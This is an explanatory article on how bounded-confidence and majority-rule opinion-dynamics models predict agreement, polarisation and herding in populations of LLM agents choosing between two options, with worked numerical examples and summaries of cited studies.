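# Bounded-confidence and majority-rule models as predictors of agreement and polarisation among LLM agents

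## What is being predicted when LLM agents repeatedly choose between two options?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions change in a population whose members influence one another. A model in this field specifies each individual's opinion, who their contacts are, and how individuals revise their opinions after hearing from those contacts. Researchers use this information to calculate the state in which the whole population ends up. For about fifty years they applied these models to people, and since about 2023 they have also applied them to large language models (LLMs). LLMs are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they reply in text to a written instruction called a prompt.

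An LLM agent is a language model prompted to act as one member of a population. Such agents already write software in teams, debate answers to hard problems and post on social media. In each of these settings, one agent's output becomes another's input, so the group's answer can differ from what most of its members would have said alone. Two older models of human opinion predict when such a group will agree and when it will split. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's bounded-confidence model, individuals ignore opinions too far from their own. In Serge Galam's majority-rule model, individuals meet in small groups and adopt the opinion held by most of their group.

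### The basic experiment

A researcher connects N agents in a fixed network, which determines whose verdicts each agent sees, and gives every agent a starting verdict, A or B. The researcher then sends one agent a prompt that lists its neighbours' current verdicts and asks for a verdict. The reply replaces the agent's old verdict. The agents keep taking turns this way until they all agree or a time limit runs out.

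Suppose seven agents have to judge whether goldfish forget everything within seconds, with A for "true" and B for "false". They form a ring, and each sees the two nearest agents on each side. Agents 1, 2, 4 and 7 start with A, and agents 3, 5 and 6 start with B. Agent 3 updates first, and its prompt shows three As and one B. If it switches to A, agent 5 also sees three As and one B, and if agent 5 then switches, agent 6 sees four As. Three updates can thus bring all seven to agree on a false claim. But an LLM agent may answer B whatever its neighbours answer, because its training text probably included the facts about goldfish.

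De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed that complication by giving the agents a choice with no correct answer. They show each agent a list of all the other agents, described as "friends", each with a random name and an opinion, and ask which opinion it wants to support. The prompt omits the agent's own current opinion. The options are the letters k and z, because LLMs offered "yes" and "no" lean strongly towards "yes", and the experimenters swap the letters at random so that any preference for one cancels out. Half of the agents start with each opinion.

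A bounded-confidence or majority-rule model has to predict how often each outcome occurs from a given starting split between the two options. An LLM picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce A on one occasion and B on the next, and a single run is weak evidence. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran populations of 50 agents 25 times from each of seven starting splits.

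### Collective opinion

One number summarises the state of the population. The collective opinion m is the number of agents choosing A minus the number choosing B, divided by the size of the population:

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

In a population of 10 it takes these values, among others:

| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +1 |
| 8 | 2 | +0.6 |
| 6 | 4 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
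| 3 | 7 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 10 | −1 |

When one agent switches, m changes by 2/N, which is 0.2 here. The share of agents choosing A is (1 + m)/2, so m = +0.6 means that 80% of the population has chosen A. The seven agents on the ring start at m = 1/7 and pass through 3/7 and 5/7 before reaching 1.

### Consensus, polarisation, disorder and herding

Consensus means that all agents give the same verdict, so m is +1 or −1. Anything less is at best near-consensus. For example, if 49 of 50 agents choose the option coded +1, m is 0.96.

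When m is near 0, the population may be polarised, with two camps whose members keep their verdicts, or disordered, with a roughly even split but individual agents who keep switching. With ten agents over ten rounds, if five always choose A and five always choose B, m is 0 throughout and nobody switches. If each agent instead tosses a coin in every round, m still averages 0, but the ten agents together make about 50 switches. The coin tosses also make m fluctuate, typically by 1/√N, which is about 0.32 for ten agents. For a thousand agents this falls to about 0.03, and a graph of m over time then looks almost the same in both cases.

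The remedy is to record each agent's verdicts as well as the total. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) count how often each agent changes sides over eight rounds, from "frozen" agents that never switch to "oscillators" that switch more than twice. To detect wavering within a round, they also ask each agent for its vote five times in every round, score the votes +1 or −1 and average them. An agent that votes the same way all five times scores +1 or −1, while one that splits three to two scores +0.2 or −0.2. They call the population average of the squared scores conviction. An evenly split population of firm agents has the same m as one whose agents all split three to two, but its conviction is 1 rather than 0.04.

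"Lasting" has to mean lasting for the length of the run, and "polarisation" here always means two camps that persist. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007), in *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, complain that researchers have used "polarisation" with opposite meanings, and themselves apply it whenever two opinions survive out of many possible ones. With only two options, that definition would cover every population short of consensus, including one whose agents choose at random. In psychology, "group polarization" is the movement of a whole group towards a more extreme position on one side, which is closer to consensus than to a split (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *Opinion dynamics*).

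Herding differs from the other three because it concerns why an agent reaches a verdict. An agent herds when it follows others' choices against its own judgement, or without considering it. Consensus alone is not evidence of herding. If ten agents all call the goldfish claim false, they may have followed one another, or each may have given the answer it would have given alone.

We therefore need to know what the agents choose alone. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using an experiment in which agents took turns recommending songs, each acting once. For every LLM they tested, 1,440 agents chose without information about the others, while sixteen separate populations of 720 saw running totals of earlier recommendations. They measured herding with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure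 of how much one distribution differs from another. With two options, if 30% of agents choose A alone and 90% choose it when they see the totals, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. The divergence is 0 if seeing the totals doesn't change the proportions.

Even when the divergence is 0, agents may be blindly following the crowd to a position they would have reached anyway. Varying the starting opinions helps show whether they are. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, had agents state opinions from 0 to 100, started the groups at different averages and compared each group's final average with its initial one. If a group ends at the same value from every start, the LLM's own answer explains the result, whereas a final value that depends on the start shows that the members influenced one another. The same test works for two options: some populations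 can start with nine As to one B and others with nine Bs to one A. If both kinds finish at B, the LLM's preference explains the result. If each finishes with its initial majority's choice, the agents are following the majority, and they are herding wherever that choice differs from the one they make alone.

### Choices that shape the result

Experiments that share this outline differ in ways that can change the outcome, such as the order in which agents update. For example, ten agents might sit on a ring with alternating verdicts (A, B, A, B and so on), each seeing its two immediate neighbours and adopting their verdict when they agree. If all ten update at once, every agent switches in every round, forever, and m stays at 0. If they update one at a time, the first agent to move joins its two neighbours, m shifts to +0.2 or −0.2, and the alternation is broken, so the endless switching is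 due only to simultaneous updating. El and colleagues, whose agents all update together, warn of such oscillations and ran a version with staggered updates as a check.

Who sees whom matters as much. When every agent sees every other, they all face almost the same list, whereas on a network each agent may see a different one. An agent's degree, written k, is its number of neighbours. Every agent on the alternating ring has degree 2, and every agent in a fully connected population of 50 has degree 49. Many networks are uneven, with most agents having a few neighbours and a handful having very many. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used networks of 1,000 agents in which the best-connected had 155 neighbours. In uneven networks, unlike in fully connected groups, two agents can see the same fraction of neighbours on one side but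 very different numbers, such as 2 of 10 and 20 of 100. An LLM may or may not respond to these alike.

An agent with memory can stay consistent with its past. The agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* have no memory, and the prompt does not tell them which side they are on. If such agents tend to follow the majority, run on the same LLM and all see one another, nothing sustains polarisation, because nothing distinguishes the members of one camp from those of the other. Two lasting camps need some difference between agents, whether in their neighbours, their memory, the character the prompt assigns or the LLM itself. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents do have memory, and they settle on one of a set of names based on their earlier encounters.

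Some experiments show agents only each other's verdicts, while others let them argue. Verdicts can be reduced to a count, so a rule about counts has a fair chance of describing how agents respond. An argument can also persuade by its content, so one good reason can outweigh four votes. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) pair neighbouring agents to debate whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship, and let each accept, reject or ignore the other's argument. Free text is also harder to measure. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate LLM to score the agents' replies, so scoring errors affect the results.

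Most populations studied so far use a single LLM, which makes the agents more alike than any group of people. Giving the agents different personas in their prompts restores some variety. El and colleagues also mixed two LLMs in one population, with 32 agents on GPT-5.6-sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Experiment | Who sees whom | Updating | What an agent sees | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues (2024) | everyone | one at a time | verdicts | none |
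| De Marzo and colleagues (2026) | everyone | one at a time | verdicts | none |
| El and colleagues | neighbours, marked friendly or unfriendly | all at once | verdicts, each with a reason | latest messages only |
| Baumann and Starnini | neighbours | in rounds; only agents with newly sharing neighbours | number of neighbours sharing a post | none |

The last of these experiments also differs in that agents cannot unshare a post, so the number of sharers can never fall.

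### From one agent to the population

An update rule states how an agent's next opinion depends on what it sees. Two of the simplest date from the 1970s. Under DeGroot averaging, each agent replaces its numerical opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around it. In the voter model, each agent copies the opinion of one neighbour picked at random. In a third rule, which *Speaking of Opinions* (2026) calls majority dynamics, a randomly chosen agent adopts the opinion that more than half of its neighbours hold, with an extra provision for ties. The seven agents on that paper's ring followed this third rule.

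For LLM agents, the rule has to be a probability because their replies to the same prompt can vary. The adoption probability P(m) is the chance that an agent chooses A when the collective opinion it sees is m. Researchers can measure it by sending one agent the same prompt many times and counting how often it chooses A, without running a population. Baumann and Starnini sent the prompt 200 times for each situation an agent could face.

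A mean-field prediction applies that measurement to the whole group by treating every agent as if it met a random sample of the population. All agents then face the same m, and if all of them update, the expected share choosing A is P(m), so the expected new collective opinion is 2P(m) − 1. If six out of ten agents choose A, m = 0.2. If P(0.2) is 0.7, the expected next value is 0.4, and A's lead grows. If P(0.2) is 0.55, the expected next value is 0.1, and the population moves back towards an even split. Repeating the step shows where m settles. When agents update one at a time, m tends towards the same values in smaller steps.

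The mean-field assumption works well when every agent sees every other, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose ten agents form a ring, five As in a row followed by five Bs, and each sees only its two immediate neighbours. The collective opinion is 0, so the assumption implies that every agent faces an even split, but only the four agents at the two borders do. The other six have neighbours who share their verdict and so have no reason to switch. A split that looks precarious from the average can therefore be quite stable.

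### Where the two opinion models come from

Hegselmann, a philosopher, and Krause, a mathematician, published their model in 2002. It is DeGroot averaging with a limit on whom each agent listens to. Galam is a physicist, and Starnini and colleagues count an article he co-wrote in 1982 among the field's pioneering works. Physicists had long studied how a magnet forms when many atoms, each pointing up or down, line up with their neighbours, and a population choosing between two options can be modelled in much the same way. They also had reason to hope that crude assumptions would be enough, because the large-scale behaviour of many physical systems depends on a few general features and hardly at all on the details of their parts. Castellano and colleagues, who make this case, concede that people are nothing like atoms and that the field had produced far more models than tests of them.

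These researchers turned to LLM agents because they make the tests easier. Baumann and Starnini argue that a person's response to the people around them can rarely be measured directly, and that behaviour in a laboratory may differ from behaviour outside it, whereas an LLM given the same prompt responds in the same way in a measurement as in a population. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also observes that the classical models use only numbers and leave out language, which LLM agents can supply. A response measured with one prompt holds for that prompt, however, and a change in the wording, the topic or the number of neighbours may require a new measurement. Galam's model fits the experiment more closely than Hegselmann and Krause's because its individuals choose between two options, as the agents do. Hegselmann and Krause's individuals hold opinions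 on a continuous scale, and a choice of A or B does not show how far apart two agents are.

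## What does the Hegselmann-Krause model predict?

The Hegselmann-Krause model predicts that a population will agree if its members take account of opinions sufficiently different from their own. Otherwise it splits into groups that no longer influence one another. Hegselmann and Krause published the model in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation, 2002), where they asked when a group ends in agreement, in two camps or in many. Opinions in the model are numbers, which lie between 0 and 1 in the simulations. This suits questions on which two people can always compromise on a value in between, such as prices and tax rates, much better than it suits a choice between A and B.

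### The update rule

Let x_i(t) be the opinion of agent i in round t. The agent finds everyone whose opinion differs from its own by at most ε, the confidence bound, and moves to the average of their opinions:

x_i(t+1) = (sum of x_j(t) over all j with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε) / (number of such j)

Each agent includes its own opinion in the average, because its distance from itself is 0. All agents update at once. Nothing is random after the start, so the starting opinions and ε determine all later opinions. Castellano and colleagues compare ε to the range of a force between particles, with distance measured in opinion instead of space.

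On a network, an agent averages its own opinion with those of its neighbours who are within ε:

x_i(t+1) = (x_i(t) + sum of x_j(t) over neighbours j within ε) / (1 + number of such neighbours)

*The bridges to consensus* (Schawe, Fontaine and Hernández, 2021) uses this version and explains why the average has to include the agent's own opinion. If two linked agents at 0.4 and 0.6 each adopted the other's opinion, they would swap opinions forever. If each also includes its own opinion in the average, both reach 0.5 after one round.

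### Six agents, round by round

Suppose six agents who all see one another start at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the lower three and the upper three don't influence each other, because the gap between the two groups is 0.6. In the first round, the lower three all move to their average, 0.1, and the upper three all move to theirs, 0.9. The population is then polarised and never changes again.

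With ε = 0.6, the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 are just close enough to influence each other. Agent 3 now averages 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.275, and agent 4 moves to 0.725 in the same way. The other four still average only the opinions on their own side.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
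| 2 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| 3 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two inner agents pull their own camps towards the middle. By round 2, agents 1 and 2 are 0.542 from agent 4, close enough to start including its opinion directly in their averages. By round 3, all the agents are within the confidence bound of one another, so their next averages are the same.

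Raising ε further only speeds up the merger. These are all the possible outcomes for this start:

| ε | Final state | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | six separate opinions | 0 |
| 0.1 to just under 0.2 | camps at 0.1 and 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.6 | camps at 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.6 to just under 0.625 | consensus at 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.625 to just under 0.8 | consensus at 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 to just under 1 | consensus at 0.5 | 2 |
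| 1 | consensus at 0.5 | 1 |

The path changes at eight values of ε (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.625, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1), though not every change affects the outcome or the number of rounds. *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (Molignini, 2025) proves that such a list is finite for any starting opinions. It also proves that stretching or shifting the scale changes nothing if ε stretches with it. An ε of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 is therefore the same as 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, or 0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1.

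The case ε = 0.6 lies exactly on a boundary, so rounding can change the result. In the arithmetic that most programming languages use, 0.8 − 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.6, so a program may miss the link and report two camps. Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, concluded that finding every value of ε that matters requires exact fractions. Some authors define the rule with "less than ε" instead of "at most ε", and under that definition the six agents stay split at 0.6.

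### Why groups form

When every agent sees every other, an empty gap wider than ε can never close, because the agents on each side average only opinions from their own side. Hegselmann and Krause also proved that the process always stops after a finite number of rounds. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) states that any two final opinions are either identical or more than ε apart.

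Less obviously, a gap wider than ε can open where none existed. Suppose six agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with ε = 0.2. Each is within reach of the next, so a chain of influence links the two ends. The end agents have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards, while the middle two at first stay where they are. After four rounds the opinions are about 0.23, 0.29, 0.42, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.77. The agent at 0.42 now has two others within reach below it and only one above, so it moves down to 0.38. Likewise, the agent at 0.58 moves up to 0.62. The gap between them is now 0.24, which is wider than ε, so the chain breaks. The agents end in two groups, near 0.33 and 0.67.

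Hegselmann and Krause found the same mechanism in larger populations. Opinions gather near the extremes, and these dense regions then pull in agents from the sparser areas beside them. An unbroken chain guarantees consensus among up to four agents, but not among five or more.

The final opinion need not be the average of the starting ones either. If three agents start at 0, 0.4 and 0.5 with ε = 0.4, they move to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45, and then all settle at about 0.317, although their starting average was 0.3. The middle agent has more influence because it starts within ε of both others. Lorenz notes that the average is only certain to stay the same when the starting opinions are symmetric around it.

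### How large ε has to be

Most researchers start their simulations with opinions spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. Hegselmann and Krause did this with 625 agents who could all see one another's opinions. In single runs, the agents ended up with 38 separate opinions at ε = 0.01, two camps at 0.15 and consensus at 0.25. Hegselmann and Krause also ran 50 different random starts at each of 40 values of ε, and found that the two camps and the consensus were typical. At ε = 0.4 and above, the agents always agreed.

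The six agents in the first example split at ε = 0.5 because their starting opinions leave the middle empty. A threshold found with evenly spread opinions doesn't apply to a population that begins in two camps, and many experiments on LLM agents begin that way.

For large, fully connected populations, the threshold is close to 0.2. Schawe and colleagues put it at 0.1926, from simulations of up to 262,144 agents. Populations of LLM agents are much smaller, and small populations need a larger ε. Molignini (2025), in *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks*, found that 100 fully connected agents begin to agree at about 0.25. With 50 densely connected agents, the change from many groups to consensus was gradual, over a range of ε about 0.07 wide and centred near 0.25. A value of 0.22 falls within that range, so a forecast for 50 such agents would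 be uncertain even if the model is right.

A larger ε does not always bring more agreement. Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, divided a very large population into 1,000 opinion classes and lowered ε step by step. At 0.19, consensus gave way to two large groups with a small one between them. However, consensus returned at some values between 0.174 and 0.152, in no regular pattern. In these cases, three large groups formed within about eight rounds, and the few agents left between them slowly pulled the groups together. An experimenter who stopped after 20 rounds would mistake the division for a lasting one. The effect appeared with 1,001 evenly spaced agents but not with 101, so it probably matters little for today's LLM populations.

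In a 2023 paper, Hegselmann partly corrects the 2002 analysis, which had suggested smooth transitions from many opinions to two camps and then to agreement. He now calls the transitions "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". His most dramatic example is a consensus that breaks down when ε increases.

The bound can also differ by direction. In another set of simulations, Hegselmann and Krause let agents take account of opinions further above their own than below. The opinion they agreed on then moved towards the top of the scale. With these bounds, an agent could take account of another that ignored it.

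### Sparse networks and small dissenting groups

The usual summary of the network results comes from simulations that Santo Fortunato published in 2005. Starnini and colleagues report his threshold for a very large population as about 0.2 if the average degree grows with the population, and 0.5 if it stays fixed. Whether this means agreement is much harder on a sparse network depends on what counts as agreement.

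Fortunato measured how often all agents end with the same opinion, and on a sparse network one isolated agent is enough to prevent this. If ε is 0.3 and an agent at 0 has four neighbours with random opinions, the chance that all four initially differ from it by more than ε is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If they then join a large group near 0.5, the agent at 0 stays isolated permanently. With 100 neighbours, that initial chance is almost zero. Once ε reaches 0.5, even an agent at 0 or 1 can take account of a group at the centre, which is why the threshold is 0.5.

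Schawe and colleagues confirmed Fortunato's result but also measured the share of agents in the largest group. By this measure, near-consensus is easier to reach on a network than in a fully connected population. They placed 16,384 agents on a square grid, each linked to its 12 nearest neighbours, with ε = 0.15. In one run 89% of agents ended with the same opinion, although a fully connected population is still divided at that value. When they linked each agent to 20 neighbours, the share was 92%. At ε = 0.3 the largest group on the 12-neighbour grid held more than 99% of agents, and the rest formed small groups of dissenters.

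| Network (limit of a very large population) | ε at which one opinion comes to dominate |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.193 |
| Square grid, 4 neighbours | 0.175 |
| Square grid, 12 neighbours | 0.080 |
| Same grid, 1% of links rewired at random | 0.065 |
| Square grid, 20 neighbours | 0.055 |
| Random networks, average degree 10 | indistinguishable from 0 |

This happens because sparse networks preserve go-betweens. Suppose 20 agents are at 0.1, 20 are at 0.9, and two are at 0.4 and 0.6, with ε = 0.35. If everyone sees everyone, the agent at 0.4 averages its own opinion with the 0.6 and the twenty opinions of 0.1. It moves to 0.136, joining the lower camp and breaking the connection between the camps. If the same agent is linked only to one member of the lower camp and to the agent at 0.6, it moves to 0.367 and remains a go-between. Schawe and colleagues call chains of such agents bridges,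 and found that a very small number of them can eventually merge two large camps.

Sparse networks take a long time to reach near-consensus. The run that ended at 89% needed 4,899 rounds, while Hegselmann and Krause's fully connected agents settled in fewer than 15. After eight rounds, the length of El and colleagues' experiment, a sparse network could look permanently divided even though the model predicts eventual near-consensus. Schawe and colleagues suggest that real societies may only show the divided stage, because circumstances change too quickly for opinions to converge further.

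More links can therefore break up agreement. In *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions*, Molignini simulated 50 to 500 agents on 1,000 random networks at each setting, from very sparse to fully connected. Near ε = 0.2, adding links to a very sparse network at first helped a dominant opinion to form, but adding still more split the population again. In a sparse network of 200 agents with about 12 neighbours each, a majority of at least 60% could form at an ε of only 0.13. The sparsest networks never reached full consensus, even at high ε, and usually ended with more than 90% of agents in one group and a few outside it. Molignini suggests that extra links reinforce local clusters of opinion. The loss of bridges would produce the same pattern.

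The mathematically proven results are much weaker than these simulation results. *Consensus in the Hegselmann-Krause model* (Lanchier and Li, 2021) proves a minimum probability of consensus on any connected network, for a variant in which agents update at random times and leave their own opinion out of the average. If opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, the minimum is (4ε − 3)/(4ε − 2), and it applies only when ε is above 0.75. At ε = 0.9, the minimum is 37.5%.

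### What happens when there are only two opinions

If the only possible opinions are 0 for B and 1 for A, two agents are either 0 or 1 apart, so ε determines only whether agents who disagree influence each other.

If ε is below 1, each agent averages only the opinions of agents that share its verdict. That average equals the agent's own opinion, so no agent ever moves. For example, a population that starts with 49 As and one B stays that way.

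If ε is 1 or more, every neighbour counts. For an agent with k neighbours, of whom n choose A, the new opinion is

x = (s + n) / (k + 1)

where s is 1 if the agent itself currently chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. This is the share of As among the agent and its neighbours. It is usually a fraction, so it has to be rounded to give a verdict: A if x is above 1/2, B if it is below. The bounded-confidence rule has become a majority vote in which the agent has one vote among k + 1.

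With an even number of neighbours there are no ties, and the agent's own vote decides when the neighbours are evenly divided. Suppose an agent with four neighbours currently chooses A. If two neighbours choose A, x is 3/5 and the agent stays with A. If only one does, x is 2/5 and it switches. With an odd number of neighbours a tie is possible, so the rule needs a tie-breaker. If the agent keeps its current choice in a tie, it switches only when at least three more neighbours disagree with it than agree.

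When everyone sees everyone, all agents compute the same share, and the whole population adopts the initial majority's choice in a single round. A 26 to 24 majority has the same effect as a 49 to 1 majority. The adoption probability P(m) is 0 for every negative m and 1 for every positive m, so an LLM agent that chooses A 70% of the time when m = 0.2 does not follow this rule.

With rounding, the process is also no longer certain to stop. The alternating ring of ten agents keeps switching forever if all the agents update at once. Without rounding, the same agents would move to 1/3 and 2/3, then to 5/9 and 4/9, approaching agreement at 1/2. The ring with five As beside five Bs stays polarised because of the network, and ε no longer has any effect. Galam's model also uses a majority vote, but the agents vote in new small groups each time.

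### A graded opinion behind the verdict

For ε to have any effect, we have to assume that each agent has a graded opinion between 0 and 1 and that its verdict reveals only which side of 0.5 the opinion is on. Lorenz's 2006 paper mentions a proposal of this kind from 2003, in which Diemo Urbig distinguished a continuous attitude from the discrete opinion that expresses it. The number of available answers determines how accurately an agent can express its attitude, and here there are only two, A and B.

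The collective opinion m, which counts verdicts, can then be badly misleading about how far the agents agree:

| Graded opinions | Verdicts | m |
|---|---|---|
| half at 0.6, half at 0.9 | all A | +1 |
| half at 0.48, half at 0.52 | half A, half B | 0 |
| half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | half A, half B | 0 |

In the first row, with ε = 0.2, the two groups are too far apart to influence each other and will never come closer, yet they all give the same verdict. The division would appear in the verdicts only if something moved both groups down the scale. After a shift of 0.2, for example, one group would be at 0.4 and choose B, while the other would be at 0.7 and still choose A.

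The opinions of the agents in the second row differ by only 0.04, but their verdicts split evenly. If the agents can see one another's graded opinions and ε is at least 0.04, they meet at 0.5 in the next round. Verdicts alone don't distinguish them from the agents in the third row, who stay apart at any ε below 0.8.

Agents can give split verdicts even when their graded opinions are identical. The six agents with ε = 0.6 all end at exactly 0.5, where the rounding rule gives no answer. If we treat the graded opinion as the probability of choosing A, each agent chooses A with probability 0.5 in every round, so the verdicts are disordered. Asking each agent repeatedly distinguishes this case from a split between two opposed camps. The conviction measure of El and colleagues, estimated from many answers per agent, would be 0 for these six agents and 0.64 for camps at 0.1 and 0.9.

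### When agents see only verdicts

An agent also can't tell whether another's hidden opinion is within ε of its own if it sees only a choice of A or B. André Martins addressed this problem in 2008 with the continuous opinions and discrete actions (CODA) model. Each agent holds a probability p that A is the better option and chooses A if p is above 1/2. The others see the choice but not p.

The agent treats each choice it sees as evidence. It assumes that others pick the better option with some probability α greater than 1/2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives a simple update in terms of the log-odds L = ln(p/(1 − p)):

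- after seeing an A, L increases by ln(α/(1 − α));
- after seeing a B, L decreases by the same amount.

With α = 0.7, the step is 0.847. An agent at p = 0.6 has log-odds of 0.405, so a single B lowers this to −0.442, or p = 0.39, and the agent switches to B. An agent at p = 0.9 has log-odds of 2.197 and switches only after three Bs. Both would have answered A at the start, so the model can account for agents that give the same answer but differ in how much opposition they withstand.

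The predictions of Martins's rule differ sharply from those of averaging. For example, ten agents could form a ring, with five in a row starting at p = 0.6 and the other five at p = 0.4, and each agent seeing its two neighbours. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.2 or more, they all converge on 0.5. Under Martins's rule, the agents at the borders see one A and one B in each round, so their two steps cancel. Those inside each block see two supporters and become more certain every round. After three rounds, the inner As are above 0.99 and the inner Bs are below 0.01. The population polarises even though no agent ignores a neighbour. Starnini and colleagues class Martins's work with models of directional updating, in which a message in favour of one side pushes the listener further towards that side.

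The model's weak point is that an agent counts a neighbour's verdict as new evidence every time, even if the neighbour is only repeating itself. An agent that remembered the earlier verdict would stop counting repeats after the first round. The model also requires agents to store p between rounds, which memoryless agents such as those of De Marzo and colleagues cannot do.

### What could serve as the graded opinion of an LLM agent

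One candidate is the probability of each answer. A researcher can read it from the LLM's output probabilities, where the provider makes them available, or estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Counting is imprecise with few answers. When the true share is one half, five votes have a standard error of about 0.22, while the 200 repetitions that Baumann and Starnini used reduce it to about 0.035. The larger problem is that the probability may not measure the opinion the agent held beforehand. Part of it may only reflect a bias towards a particular word or letter. If the prompt already lists the neighbours' verdicts, the share of As is the adoption probability P(m), which describes how the agent responds to the group. Measuring the agent's prior opinion requires a prompt that leaves out the neighbours' verdicts but includes whatever the agent remembers.

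Equal differences in probability may not be equally important either. The gap between 0.50 and 0.60 is the same as the gap between 0.89 and 0.99 under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, but the second gap is about six times as large in log-odds.

A second candidate is stated confidence. The agent gives a verdict and says how sure it is, so 80% confidence in A becomes 0.8 and 80% confidence in B becomes 0.2. Putting this number in the next agent's prompt lets that agent see how far apart their opinions are. But stated confidence is itself generated text, and it may not match how often the agent would choose A if asked repeatedly. The experimenter can measure both and, where they differ, has to decide which one ε refers to. On questions of taste or value, stated confidence also confuses certainty with strength of preference, since an agent can be entirely sure that the options are equally good.

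The third is a rating scale. Yang's agents, for example, gave opinions from 0 to 100, which the Hegselmann-Krause rule can use directly. Shorter scales have a milder form of the problem that arises with two options. On a five-point scale, neighbouring answers are 0.25 apart, so no agent ever changes its answer if ε is below 0.25. Suppose ε is 0.25 and an agent at 0.5 sees one other agent at 0.5 and one at 0.75. The average is 0.583, which rounds back to 0.5, so the agent's answer stays the same.

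Starnini and colleagues warn that giving one side of an opinion scale the lower numbers introduces a bias, and that people treat 5 as the middle of a scale from 1 to 10, although the midpoint is 5.5. If LLM agents do the same, an agent that means to be neutral will pick 5 and be counted on the lower side. A scale whose midpoint is one of the options avoids this, but an agent that picks the midpoint has not chosen a side. An LLM may also rate A at 60 out of 100 and still answer B when told to pick one, so any test of whether LLM agents ignore distant opinions has to record both the rating and the choice.

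## What does Galam's majority-rule model predict?

Galam's model predicts that a population choosing between two options will reach consensus within a few rounds. If every group has an odd number of members, so that none can tie, the option that starts with a majority nearly always wins. A minority can win if ties occur or if a modest number of agents never change their verdict. Galam set out the model in *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry* (2002) to explain why people so often turn against a reform that most of them supported before public debate began.

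### Groups of three

In each round, the individuals form new small groups at random, and all members of a group adopt the opinion that most of them hold. Everyone's opinion has equal weight. Galam was thinking of people who meet at lunch, at the office or in a bar.

Let p be the share of the population choosing A, so that p = (1 + m)/2. In a large population, three individuals picked at random all choose A with probability p³. Exactly two of them choose A with probability 3p²(1 − p), because the one who chooses B can be any of the three. In both cases the whole group ends up choosing A, so the share after one round is

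p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

A fixed point is a share that doesn't change from one round to the next. Setting p' equal to p gives

p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0

so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. An even split is unstable: a small lead for either side grows by about half in each round. The other two fixed points are the two kinds of consensus, and both are stable. If 45% of a population choose A at the start, B wins in eight rounds:

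| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 45% | 42.5% | 38.9% | 33.6% | 26.3% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The same rule gives an adoption probability of P(m) = 1/2 + (3m − m³)/4, where m is the collective opinion of the population. At m = 0.2, for example, an individual has a 64.8% chance of choosing A next. The uncertainty comes only from the random grouping, because each individual always follows its group's majority. An LLM agent that sees the entire population and answers partly at random could have the same P(m), so a match with this curve would not show that the agents follow majorities as strictly as Galam's individuals do.

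Larger odd-sized groups have the same three fixed points but reach consensus sooner.

### Ties and the threshold for change

Groups of four can split two against two. Galam settled these ties with what he called the inertia principle: people who are in doubt keep what they have, so a group needs a clear majority before it will accept a change. If B is the existing arrangement and A the proposed reform, a group chooses A only when at least three of its four members do:

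p' = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) = 4p³ − 3p⁴

The fixed points now satisfy p(p − 1)(3p² − p − 1) = 0. Besides 0 and 1, the only one between them is

p = (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

A reform therefore needs the support of about 77% of the population at the start. If it starts with 70%, its support falls to 65%, 57%, 42%, 20% and 3% over the first five rounds, and then to almost nothing. Ties cause this decline because they are common. With 70% in favour, about 26% of groups split evenly in the first round, and all of them turn against the reform.

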